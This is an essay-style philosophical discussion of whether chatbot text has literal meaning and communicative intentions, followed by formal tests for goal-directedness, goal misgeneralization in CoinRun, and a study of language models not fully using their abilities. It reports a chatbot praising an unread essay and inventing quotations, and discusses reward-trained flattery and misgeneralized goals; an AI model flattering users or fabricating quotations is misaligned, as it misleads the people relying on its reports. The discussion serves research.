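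Some chatbot outputs carry much less information. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without retrieving it. If it would have praised any essay she sent, its praise carried no information about this one, just as a man's silence at dinner carries no information about his mood if he is silent at every meal. Later it presented lines she had never written as quotations from her work.

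Someone who can't read English learns nothing about Spain from the chatbot's answer, but an English speaker learns something because she takes "Madrid" to refer to the city and the whole sentence to be a statement about it. Philosophers disagree about whether she is right to do so.

### The argument that chatbot text is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

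1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

This makes the meaning of the words themselves depend on intentions, which goes beyond the claim that people mean something by an act only if they act with a communicative intention.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she has seen the flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although everything her listeners could see suggested the other meaning.

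Many other sentences depend on the speaker's intention for part of their meaning. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could refer to either woman, and so could "her". "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

"Madrid is the capital of Spain" has no obvious ambiguity, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. Marks on a screen have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which language's conventions apply. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she could be talking about footwear in Canadian English or the luggage space of a car in British English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that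 her intention decides which. But she can't use "boot" for part of a car when she is talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

They hold that an intention can be implicit, so speakers need not think about conventions whenever they speak. If Sita says "bat" because she thinks a mammal is stuck in the window, that is enough. A child who has never heard of a convention can therefore have the required intention.

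The "boot" example shows that something must determine which conventions apply, but not that it must be the producer's intention on that occasion. The limit in Toronto suggests that the audience and the place already help determine which conventions apply. The "bat" example is better evidence for the first premise, because in that case the audience and the place favour the wrong answer.

### What the model is supposed to lack

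Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how language models work. A model first divides text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and gives each a number. The division favours frequent strings over meaningful ones. The letters "bat" get the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same kind of program can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing marks the numbers it processes as standing for words. Because training improves the model's predictions of the next token, they say that if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

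They also compare the model with Sita when someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the question, remembers that the F train goes to a nearby station, and says so because she believes it. The model calculates how likely each token is to come next and picks one partly at random. Sita may choose between several wordings, but all of them express the same belief. The model's options need not share anything like a belief, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

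The point about "bat" holds only at the first step of this process. Stone and Stojnić explain that a modern model then adjusts its representation of each token based on the surrounding text. During training, the model's representations of "racket" when it appears near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those when it appears near "din" and "banging", because separating them improves the model's predictions. They cite studies that found that language models distinguish fine-grained word senses this way.

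Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that two internal states can differ without either being *about* sports equipment. But this changes the argument from a claim that the model fails to tell the two senses apart to a claim that nothing inside the model refers to anything outside it. The same difficulty arose when we asked whether a torpedo's reference value specified a ship or a noise.

### Why the text seems meaningful

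If chatbot text means nothing, it is surprising that people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling through sand leaves a trail that happens to look like an English sentence. Anyone who finds the trail will read it automatically, even if she knows an ant made it. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and think that readers give chatbot text meaning in the same way.

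The pretence can produce knowledge. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Strictly speaking, "bat" means nothing here. But the answer is relevant to her question only if "bat" stands for the animal, and it would be obviously false if "bat" stood for a cricket bat. She therefore chooses the animal reading, which is more likely to teach her something. On this account she learns from the chatbot without accepting its testimony, because it hasn't asserted anything.

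This account works best when the user can already tell which reading is sensible. It works less well for a case that Stone and Stojnić take from the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It named almost a dozen, all of them real, and his children now attend one. Klein found it by reading the output as ordinary English, without knowing in advance which names would make the answer true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that his pretence was useful, but they still need to explain why pretending works so much better with a chatbot than with an ant's trail, which would almost never lead anyone to a camp. The obvious explanation is that the chatbot's output follows the conventions of English and depends on text by people who used those conventions to write about real camps.

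Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that following a pattern isn't always enough for meaning. Some philosophers say that the word "and" gets its meaning from the inferences it permits, such as inferring "A and B" from A together with B. A model that follows these rules would then mean "and" by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical switch can have the same structure, giving a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. The pattern expresses "and" only if the things it connects are already true or false. So we need some other explanation of how the words in a chatbot's sentence could be about Madrid and Spain.

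### Reference by inheritance

A model's words may inherit their reference from the people whose text it learned from. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student called Luke who has never heard of the mathematician Peano. He reads one short article that wrongly credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats the claim in a text message. Gödel proved this, so Luke's message is false, but it is still about Peano, even though everything Luke believes about the man fits Gödel better. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history runs back through the article and other people's use of the name to Peano himself.

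Speakers also rely on experts. Someone who can't tell a beech from an elm still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because her word stands for whatever the experts call beeches. Reference doesn't depend in either case on experience of the thing or on accurate beliefs about it, which language models most obviously lack. A model trained on Luke's article has received the same name with the same history.

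Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything. They admit they have no decisive argument that a model belongs to the community whose history matters, but they think its ordinary-looking use of language makes it seem closer to Luke than to the ants.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke, who helped to develop this view of reference. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, my word no longer refers to the emperor. Kripke concluded that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to belong to the community. They see no clear argument that models lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such a general intention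 is not enough, because we couldn't tell from it which meaning of "bat" a speaker had in mind.

They raise a similar problem for Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who proposed in 2021 that a system's word refers to the main source of the information it received about that word in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the relevant text is about a famous boxer, then on this proposal the name might refer to him even when a bank's chatbot is telling another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to taking the most common source in all the training text, but it is weaker against a theory that uses the conversation to narrow down which Muhammad is relevant.

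### Words without an intention to use them

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as a conflict between three propositions: that chatbot talk is meaningful, that meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. At least one of these must be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as chatbots.

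Stone and Stojnić's best evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae*, but says "rats" instead of "cats". Her answer is false, and she loses the point even if everyone realises it was a slip. So she used the word "rats", with its usual meaning, without intending to. On common psychological models of speech, the concept she wants to express activates an entry in her mental dictionary. The activation spreads to related entries, and the most active entry is selected. Stone and Stojnić hold that the word she uses is the one this process selects, whatever she intended.

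The history of an entry determines which word it is. "Racket" meaning sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" meaning noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. Someone who names her aardvark Napoleon has created a new word that is spelled like the old one, so we don't need an intention to explain why it doesn't refer to the emperor.

This account also explains Sita's mistake about the bat. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. She also intended that word, so her case doesn't show whether selection or intention fixes the meaning. The quiz case does, and it supports Stone and Stojnić. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is a thought that leads someone to speak, and the thought behind the contestant's slip was about cats. They would apparently have to say that the contestant either said something true about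 cats or said nothing at all, and a quizmaster would accept neither description.

Stone and Stojnić also deny that intentions determine what pronouns refer to. They discuss the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". The speaker obviously means Thatcher. Yet people who hear it without special stress on "her" think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. If listeners looked for the most plausible intention, they would immediately take "her" to mean Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that English has a rule that when two clauses draw a parallel, a pronoun in object position refers to whoever was in object position in the first clause.

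Such rules help only once it is clear how the clauses are related. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" could describe two similar acts, in which case Liz poked Stanley, or Liz's reaction, in which case she poked Phil. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two structures with the same words. If a chatbot outputs the sentence, something in the model has to select one of them. Stone and Stojnić give evidence that models distinguish word senses, but much less evidence that models select one of these structures. Some chatbot sentences may therefore have no definite meaning even if Stone and Stojnić's theory is right.

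A defender of intentions could also point out that slips happen to people who usually say what they intend, so one unintended word doesn't show that a language could exist if nobody ever intended anything. But Stone and Stojnić don't need that conclusion. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs are moves in chess although the program doesn't follow the rules intentionally. People established the rules of chess and the conventions of English, and a program can produce a legal move or a false sentence without having helped establish them.

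This seems to me the better view of "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The sentence has its literal meaning, and the chatbot would have produced a falsehood if it had written "Seville" instead of "Madrid". Stone and Stojnić think critics of chatbots should want this result. To complain that ChatGPT invented quotations from Guinzburg's essays, we have to treat its output as claims about what she wrote. Someone who thinks the output is meaningless can say only that it tends to give readers false beliefs.

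### Libraries, librarians and new names

Many people treat chatbots as mere copying devices, though Stone and Stojnić do not. On the view that Lederman and Mahowald call "bibliotechnism" in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, and it passes on meaning that people have put into text. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. The first problem Lederman and Mahowald raise for this view is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. They think this can be answered. Starting with very simple programs that choose each word based on the few before it, they argue that even new text can derive its meaning from old text.

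Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves meaning and a language model does not. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but gives its sentences very different meanings. A model trained on the same text, but written by this community, would learn the same things and give the same outputs. They argue that the model is therefore not sensitive to whether its output is intelligible. But speakers of English\* could also understand that output, though they would take it to mean something else. The example shows that nothing inside the model fixes what its words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen would accept this, because they think history fixes what Luke's words mean too.

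New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe him. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the French Revolution, joined the committee that oversaw the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But nobody had called him that before, so the model can't have copied the connection from its training text.

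Lederman and Mahowald argue that this is simpler to explain if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Whether that explanation is true depends partly on what it takes to have such states. According to interpretationism, a system has them if attributing them makes the best sense of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone with some confidence in this theory should take new names as evidence that language models have intentions. Someone who rejects the theory can treat talk of the model's intentions as a convenience.

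Stone and Stojnić answer with the example of a friend who plays the same game. He wants to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but gets his history wrong and gives a description that fits Robespierre. They say that "Marion Starlight" still refers to Robespierre, so the friend's intention doesn't matter. This is less convincing than their other examples. Luke's belief fits Gödel, but his word refers to Peano, so fitting a description isn't enough. Many people would say that the friend was talking about Barras and got the facts wrong. Stone and Stojnić could reply that introducing a name differs from repeating one, but a speaker's intention seems most important when they are introducing a name.

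By 2025 Cappelen and Dever had gone much further than their earlier theory of reference. Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever now defend a "Whole Hog Thesis", the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and has knowledge and desires. Cappelen and Dever want philosophers to revise theories of meaning and mind that were built around human beings. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be for ChatGPT.

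| | Does the sentence have a literal meaning? | Does the chatbot have intentions? |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, readers only pretend that it does | None that could give its words meaning |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes, through conventions and the history of its words | Probably not, but the sentence doesn't need them |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Its words may well refer | They leave open whether it has a very slight one |
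| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, and much of its meaning may derive from other text | New names are evidence of them, if interpretationism is true |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes |

### A language that nobody speaks on purpose

In *Language without communication intention*, which he wrote in 1981 and published in 2018, Galen Strawson asks whether there could be a language without any communicative intentions. He describes a community called the As. Thoughts occur to them in what seems to be English, and sometimes they voice a thought involuntarily. For example, one of them says where mushrooms are growing, and another who hears it goes there and gathers some. The As cannot speak on purpose, and they have no concept of communicating intentionally. But they all automatically hear the sounds as sentences and understand them in the same way. Strawson thinks that they share a language.

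His reason is that we don't intentionally hear words as meaningful either. We can't help understanding a remark in our own language. He imagines a man with brain damage who has lost the idea of intentional communication but still learns from science textbooks. If that is possible, we can understand language without thinking about anyone's communicative intentions, although most of us may need to think about them to learn it.

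Strawson's second community, the Bs, is a harder case for the chatbot than the As. The Bs make the same sounds and movements as the As but have no experiences. When one of them emits "Jack is drowning", others run to the river and pull Jack out. Strawson holds that the word "Jack" still doesn't refer to anyone, because a being without experience understands nothing. He takes this to be evident, and compares the Bs to pocket calculators. Like Searle's claim about thermostats, the claim will not persuade anyone who already doubts it. It is also hard to reconcile with the robots that evolved to signal food, because selection seemed to give their lights content although nobody supposes that the robots had experiences.

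Strawson allows the immediate source of the sounds to be something without experience, such as a tape recorder, as long as a being that understands them is suitably involved in causing them. A star that happened to emit *King Lear* in Morse code would not meet this condition, even if astronomers could read it. A chatbot falls between the recorder and the star. People who understood their own words wrote its training text. When it says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, its output resembles a recording, because many of those people wrote the same thing. When it produces a sentence that nobody has written before, those people understood the words in it, but none of them ever understood the sentence as a whole. It is unclear whether their involvement is enough to meet Strawson's condition.

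### Whether reward training could supply the intention

Even if the sentence about Madrid has its literal meaning, the chatbot may not mean anything by it. On Grice's analysis, to mean something the chatbot would have to intend the user to form a belief partly by recognising that intention. *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions* (2020) denies that communicative intentions constitute what even human speakers mean, so on that view the lack of them wouldn't by itself show that the chatbot means nothing. Keiser (2022), in *Language without information exchange*, grounds language in the simpler act of using an utterance to direct attention. That would be a lower standard, but the chatbot would still have to be using its words for that purpose.

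Reward training is the most promising source of such a purpose. After a model learns to predict text, people judge which of its outputs they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and further training makes the chatbot produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. The effect of the chatbot's text on readers therefore helps shape its later text. This process resembles the way selection shaped the robots' lights, and it makes chatbot answers more like signals than the number lists in the owl experiment were.

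Stone and Stojnić doubt that this amounts to a communicative intention. Their reasons are:

- A reward model scores pieces of text, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey a particular proposition. A user might ask, "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P". A chatbot that has learned to flatter could answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right, simply because people like to hear "yes".
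- An intention commits an agent to an outcome and rules out some later options. Reward training produces outputs that score well, and it is unclear whether this involves any commitment.
- The reward reflects what many hired raters preferred, not what the present user thinks. Raters may also prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with understanding or believing it.
- Grice requires the audience to be influenced by recognising the speaker's intention. It is hard to see what in a reward model would correspond to that.

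They think these doubts also apply to more recent chatbots, which may retrieve documents or write out their reasoning before they answer. In their view, this can make the output more coherent, but the same reward model still guides the choice.

The best reply is that these are mostly facts about the training, whereas the question is about what the training produced. Natural selection favored our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for conveying propositions, yet people have communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue from training when they say that a model trained to predict tokens could intend only to predict tokens, but by the same reasoning people could intend only to have children.

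The reply also deals with the hired raters. A child learns to talk from her parents' reactions and later uses what she has learned to inform strangers. Being understood often helps a chatbot get a good rating, so training could have produced a state that represents what the user should come to believe and guides the choice of words toward that belief. This shows only that reward training might supply an intention. Flattery can also earn a good rating, and it requires no concern for whether the user believes the truth.

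If training did produce such a state, we would have to look for it inside the model as well as in its behaviour. Kwon (2026) looked for a related state in *They Infer What You Meant*, a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher whose results need replication. Kwon gave language models messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The messages all ended with the same words, but an earlier sentence showed whether the sender wanted praise or criticism. Kwon then used a simple classifier, called a probe, to try to recover the sender's wish from the model's internal activity just before it replied.

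In six models, the probe reached 100% accuracy on phrasings it had not seen in training, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. When the wish was only implied, for instance by the remark that the birdhouse was a birthday present, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier. One of the smaller models nevertheless offered unrequested feedback to about a third of the people who wanted praise. The unrequested feedback almost stopped when Kwon adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction related to the sender's wish.

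If these results hold up, they count against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that information about what a text is for gets lost when a model encodes it. But the results concern the *user's* intention. Someone can work out what a letter-writer wanted without intending to write back, and a model can represent a user's wish for praise without intending anything by its reply. Reward training also doesn't seem to have produced this ability, since the probe was already 99% accurate in two models that Kwon tested before they had any training as assistants.

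To show that a chatbot has a communicative intention, we would need evidence that it aims to be understood, not just to satisfy the user. The experiment with children who got the right toy by accident suggests a test. Suppose a chatbot recommends the 10:15 train because it is direct, and the user replies, "Great, I'll take it, since it's the cheapest". She is pleased and will catch the right train, so a chatbot that aimed only at approval would have no reason to correct her. One that aimed to be understood would explain that it had recommended the train for a different reason. A single correction would be weak evidence, though, because the training text contains many examples of people clearing up misunderstandings, and the chatbot might only be imitating them.

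## A mouse in a grid: tests for whether a program has a goal

Before asking what a chatbot aims at, we need a way to test whether a program aims at anything. Several groups of researchers have tried to find one using cases small enough to calculate. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise, and the mouse can't see which.

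A mouse that sets off right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9), or if it slips and the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1). This gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese, compared with 30% if it sets off left. So a mouse that wants cheese should go right, but a clockwork mouse that can only go right would behave the same way.

### Changing what a move does

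Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions from what it observes. A firm is an agent because it would charge a different price if its customers reacted to prices differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

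The table shows what the mouse should do as the ice and the cheese change.

| Chance that it moves the way it set off | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Gets cheese if it sets off right | Gets cheese if it sets off left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the mouse many times under the original conditions, until its habits settle, and record which way it goes.
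2. Put the cheese mostly on the left and let the mouse learn about the change. If it now goes left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.
3. Put the cheese back and make the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips. If it now sets off left, its policy depends on what its moves do.
4. Give the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, and change the ice again. If it no longer responds, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
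5. Make its moves irrelevant to where it ends up, and move the cheese again. If it still changed direction, the cheese would be turning it as wind turns a weathervane, and not because of anything the move achieves.

A mouse that adapts in steps 2 and 3 but not in steps 4 and 5 is an agent with cheese as its goal. The clockwork mouse fails at step 2.

Powers's disturbance test involves pushing on a variable and checking for resistance, whereas this one involves changing the effects of the system's own actions. A thermostat passes Powers's test but fails this one. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep calling for heat as the room got colder, making it colder still. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat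 together with the process that created it is.

The proof that the procedure identifies agents and goals correctly assumes that an agent always does what is best for it. The procedure could therefore mistake a real mouse that learned slowly for a mechanism without a goal. The result also depends on what the researchers record. If they leave out the cheese and record only where the mouse ends up, the procedure will label the position as the goal. This is a form of Scheffler's problem that the same behaviour can fit several goals, since an experiment can distinguish only the goals that someone thought to include.

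### Comparing a goal with a habit

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, leave the surroundings alone and compare two explanations of what a system does. On the agent explanation, it takes the best action for some goal, apart from a certain rate of errors. On the device explanation, it has a habitual response to each situation. They start by treating the two as equally likely and then apply Bayes' rule:

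chance that it is an agent = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent explanation, averaged over the possible goals and error rates. D is the probability of the same behaviour under the device explanation, averaged over the possible habits.

Suppose the mouse on the ice sets off right ten times out of ten. By their formulas, the explanations "it wants the cheese" and "it goes right" each give this result a probability of 1/11, so the chance that the mouse is an agent stays at 50%. Kenton and colleagues object to the method because, when a system makes a single two-way choice, its behaviour is already so simple to describe that mentioning a goal can't make the description shorter.

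The method does better if the mouse can see the cheese. If the cheese appears five times on each side and the mouse goes toward it every time, one goal still explains all ten moves, so A is still 1/11. A device now needs two habits, one for each side, so D falls to 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The chance that the mouse is an agent rises to 36/47, about 77%. After a hundred such trials, it would be 96%.

In their own experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a larger grid that contained four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was ahead by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was ahead by about 900 to one. That figure was about 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because habits would rarely take it to such a distant balloon. When the triangle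 headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the agent explanation was ahead only after the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal. Xu and Rivera point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that all these tests used small grids.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". They contrast it with the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, a network that only reacts to the position on the board, as the thermostat only reacts to the temperature. But a mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The network would fail Kenton's test, since nothing in it would change if someone reversed the rules for winning. So a program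 can be easy to predict from a goal even though it cannot adapt its policy to serve that goal.

### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. In their version of the mouse, there is no ice, and the mouse sees the cheese on the left or the right equally often. The score is the average, over the mouse's moves, of

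log(probability of the move if it seeks cheese) − log(probability of the move if it moves at random)

The cheese-seeking model can have any level of competence, and the researchers use whichever level predicts the mouse best. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model then also goes toward it 80% of the time, and, with natural logarithms:

- Predicting from cheese-seeking: 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
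- Predicting at random: log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
- Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. The score for a series of moves is the sum of the scores for each move.

This is the calculation we used for the fuel gauge, in different units. If we take the gauge's goal to be matching the level in the tank, a gauge that is right 90% of the time scores 0.37, nearly twice as much as the mouse. The definition excludes goals that a system cannot affect, so the gauge can't have the goal of a full tank, but it can have the goal of matching the level because the needle's position affects whether the two match. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on which variables we pick, and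 they treat it as a measure of the evidence for a goal. That evidence still needs careful handling, because it is stronger for the fuel gauge than for the mouse.

We can apply their formula to a thermostat, though they don't discuss one. If the room is too cold half the time, and the thermostat heats it exactly when it is too cold, the thermostat scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse.

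| | What the test compares | Result for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | The policy before and after a change in what actions do | Not an agent, unless we include its designers |
| Orseau and colleagues | A goal and a set of habits | About even |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A goal and random behaviour | Top score |

The last two results differ because almost any regular device is easier to predict than a coin toss, and the thermostat's top score shows little more than that it behaves regularly. Kenton's test differs from both because it concerns conditions that the system has not met yet. On the icy grid, the clockwork mouse would also get the top score from MacDermott's formula, since going right happens to be best there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that measuring behaviour in altered surroundings might separate true goals from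 spurious ones.

### Feedback in training and feedback in use

Engineers often train a program by reward and then freeze its policy before using the program. A program trained on the original icy grid would learn to go right. If someone moved most of the cheese to the left after its policy was frozen, the program would keep going right and get cheese only 30% of the time. The program learned its policy through error correction, but it can no longer correct that policy.

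A frozen program may still be able to correct its moves, as the evolved robots did when they steered with fixed connections. In a longer corridor, one that could smell the cheese might slip, detect that the smell was weaker, and turn round. A program that had memorised a list of moves could not correct the slip, although the same kind of training might have produced it.

Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces. A language model may be an exception. They note that people are easy to test because we can tell them that their actions now have different effects. We can do the same with a language model. If we tell it in its instructions that the ice now reverses every move, it may choose left without any change to its parameters, and it would then have adapted as the test requires.

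Worley (2021), in *The Purpose of Purpose*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that purpose is feedback optimising for a target. The essay develops an earlier post, *The Teleological Mechanism*, which starts from the 1943 cybernetics paper and holds that a system "cares" if it uses its own power to bring the world into a state it is aiming for. Worley answers the apparent counterexample of a frozen program, which receives no feedback, by arguing that the feedback is hidden because it happened during training. Similarly, a spoon is not a feedback system, but someone shaped it to serve a purpose.

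The spoon weakens the argument because it serves a purpose without having one, a distinction Jonas accused the cyberneticians of missing. The claim is also very hard to refute if we may always go back to whatever made a thing, since nearly every useful object has a feedback loop somewhere in its history. But the claim makes a testable prediction if it means that a trained program's purpose is the target of the loop that trained it.

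### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bears on this prediction. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The program got a reward only for reaching a coin, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program generally ignored it and competently reached the end of the level.

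*CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment, in which the trained program got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline program got it in 55.5%, and the small difference could be due to the trained program being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained program seems to have picked up coins because they were on its path, rather than because it was seeking them.

Its behaviour in training could not have revealed this, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" required the same moves in those levels. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other, so watching another hundred thousand levels of the same kind would not have changed the odds. MacDermott's score would also have been the same for both goals.

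Moving the coin separates these two goals, but not every pair. The program may have been heading for the wall or just going right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that all such tests, including those that look inside a program, face the problem of telling a goal from a more specific one. For example, MacDermott and colleagues gave a program a target region at the edge of a grid and enlarged the region from one square to four. The score for reaching the region fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because the task was easier and success was weaker evidence of a goal. When they searched for whichever goal fitted best, the score stayed above 32. The program always went for the nearest squares in the region, so a narrower goal than reaching the region predicted its behavior better.

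We can be surer of the training process's target in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random more often during training, the resulting programs were more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to produce a program that could find them anywhere. The training process therefore adapts to the coin's location, much as Kenton's test requires, and its target is the coin. But when the coin was always at the end, the same process produced a program that ran past coins.

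This counts against the idea that a program's purpose is the target of its training loop, because we would predict the program's behaviour wrongly if we thought its purpose was to get the coin. Worley could say that it was a badly made tool, like a spoon with a hole in it. But the program was good at getting to the end of the level, and a hole in a spoon doesn't make it good at something else. The program's training explains how it acquired that skill, but the researchers had to move the coin to find out what it would use the skill for.

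### Language models that hold back

Users normally tell a language model what its goal is, so researchers can ask how fully it pursues a goal they already know. Simple success is a poor measure, because a model might fail through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

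goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 cm, and making full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If the model averages 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because 16 is halfway between the two. A less able model could score 1 with shorter towers if it made full use of its abilities.

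The researchers used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error was 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen. Besides building the tallest tower, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, they had to build these towers while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with an extract from Wikipedia. The hardest version combined everything. To estimate the models' abilities, the researchers tested the component skills separately and simulated how well a model with those skills would do.

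They ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may not have fallen short at all. Models that could estimate a block's height well as a separate task often took too few measurements when the estimate was part of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

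Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as unwillingness, but keeping track of several subtasks may itself be an ability, which testing the subtasks one at a time would miss. A model might fail to measure again because it forgot rather than because it was unwilling. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, which gives their description some support, although a general weakness at combining skills might be consistent too. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the simulator's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

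The measure doesn't show that a model has a goal of its own. A thermostat would plausibly score 1, because it has no unused abilities. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still treats "goal" and "belief" as terms that need precise definitions. It notes that we can meanwhile measure the hardest tasks that a system completes about half the time, but that this doesn't tell us what a goal is.

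### The intention with which an agent acts

When the mouse runs to the right, it gets the cheese, and the floor may creak every time too. The mouse runs to get the cheese, not to make the floor creak. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that captures this difference. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to lead to that outcome. If going left were sure to bring the cheese, it would be just as good as going right, so the mouse intends to get the cheese. If going left were only sure to make the floor creak, going right would still be better, so the mouse doesn't intend to make the floor creak.

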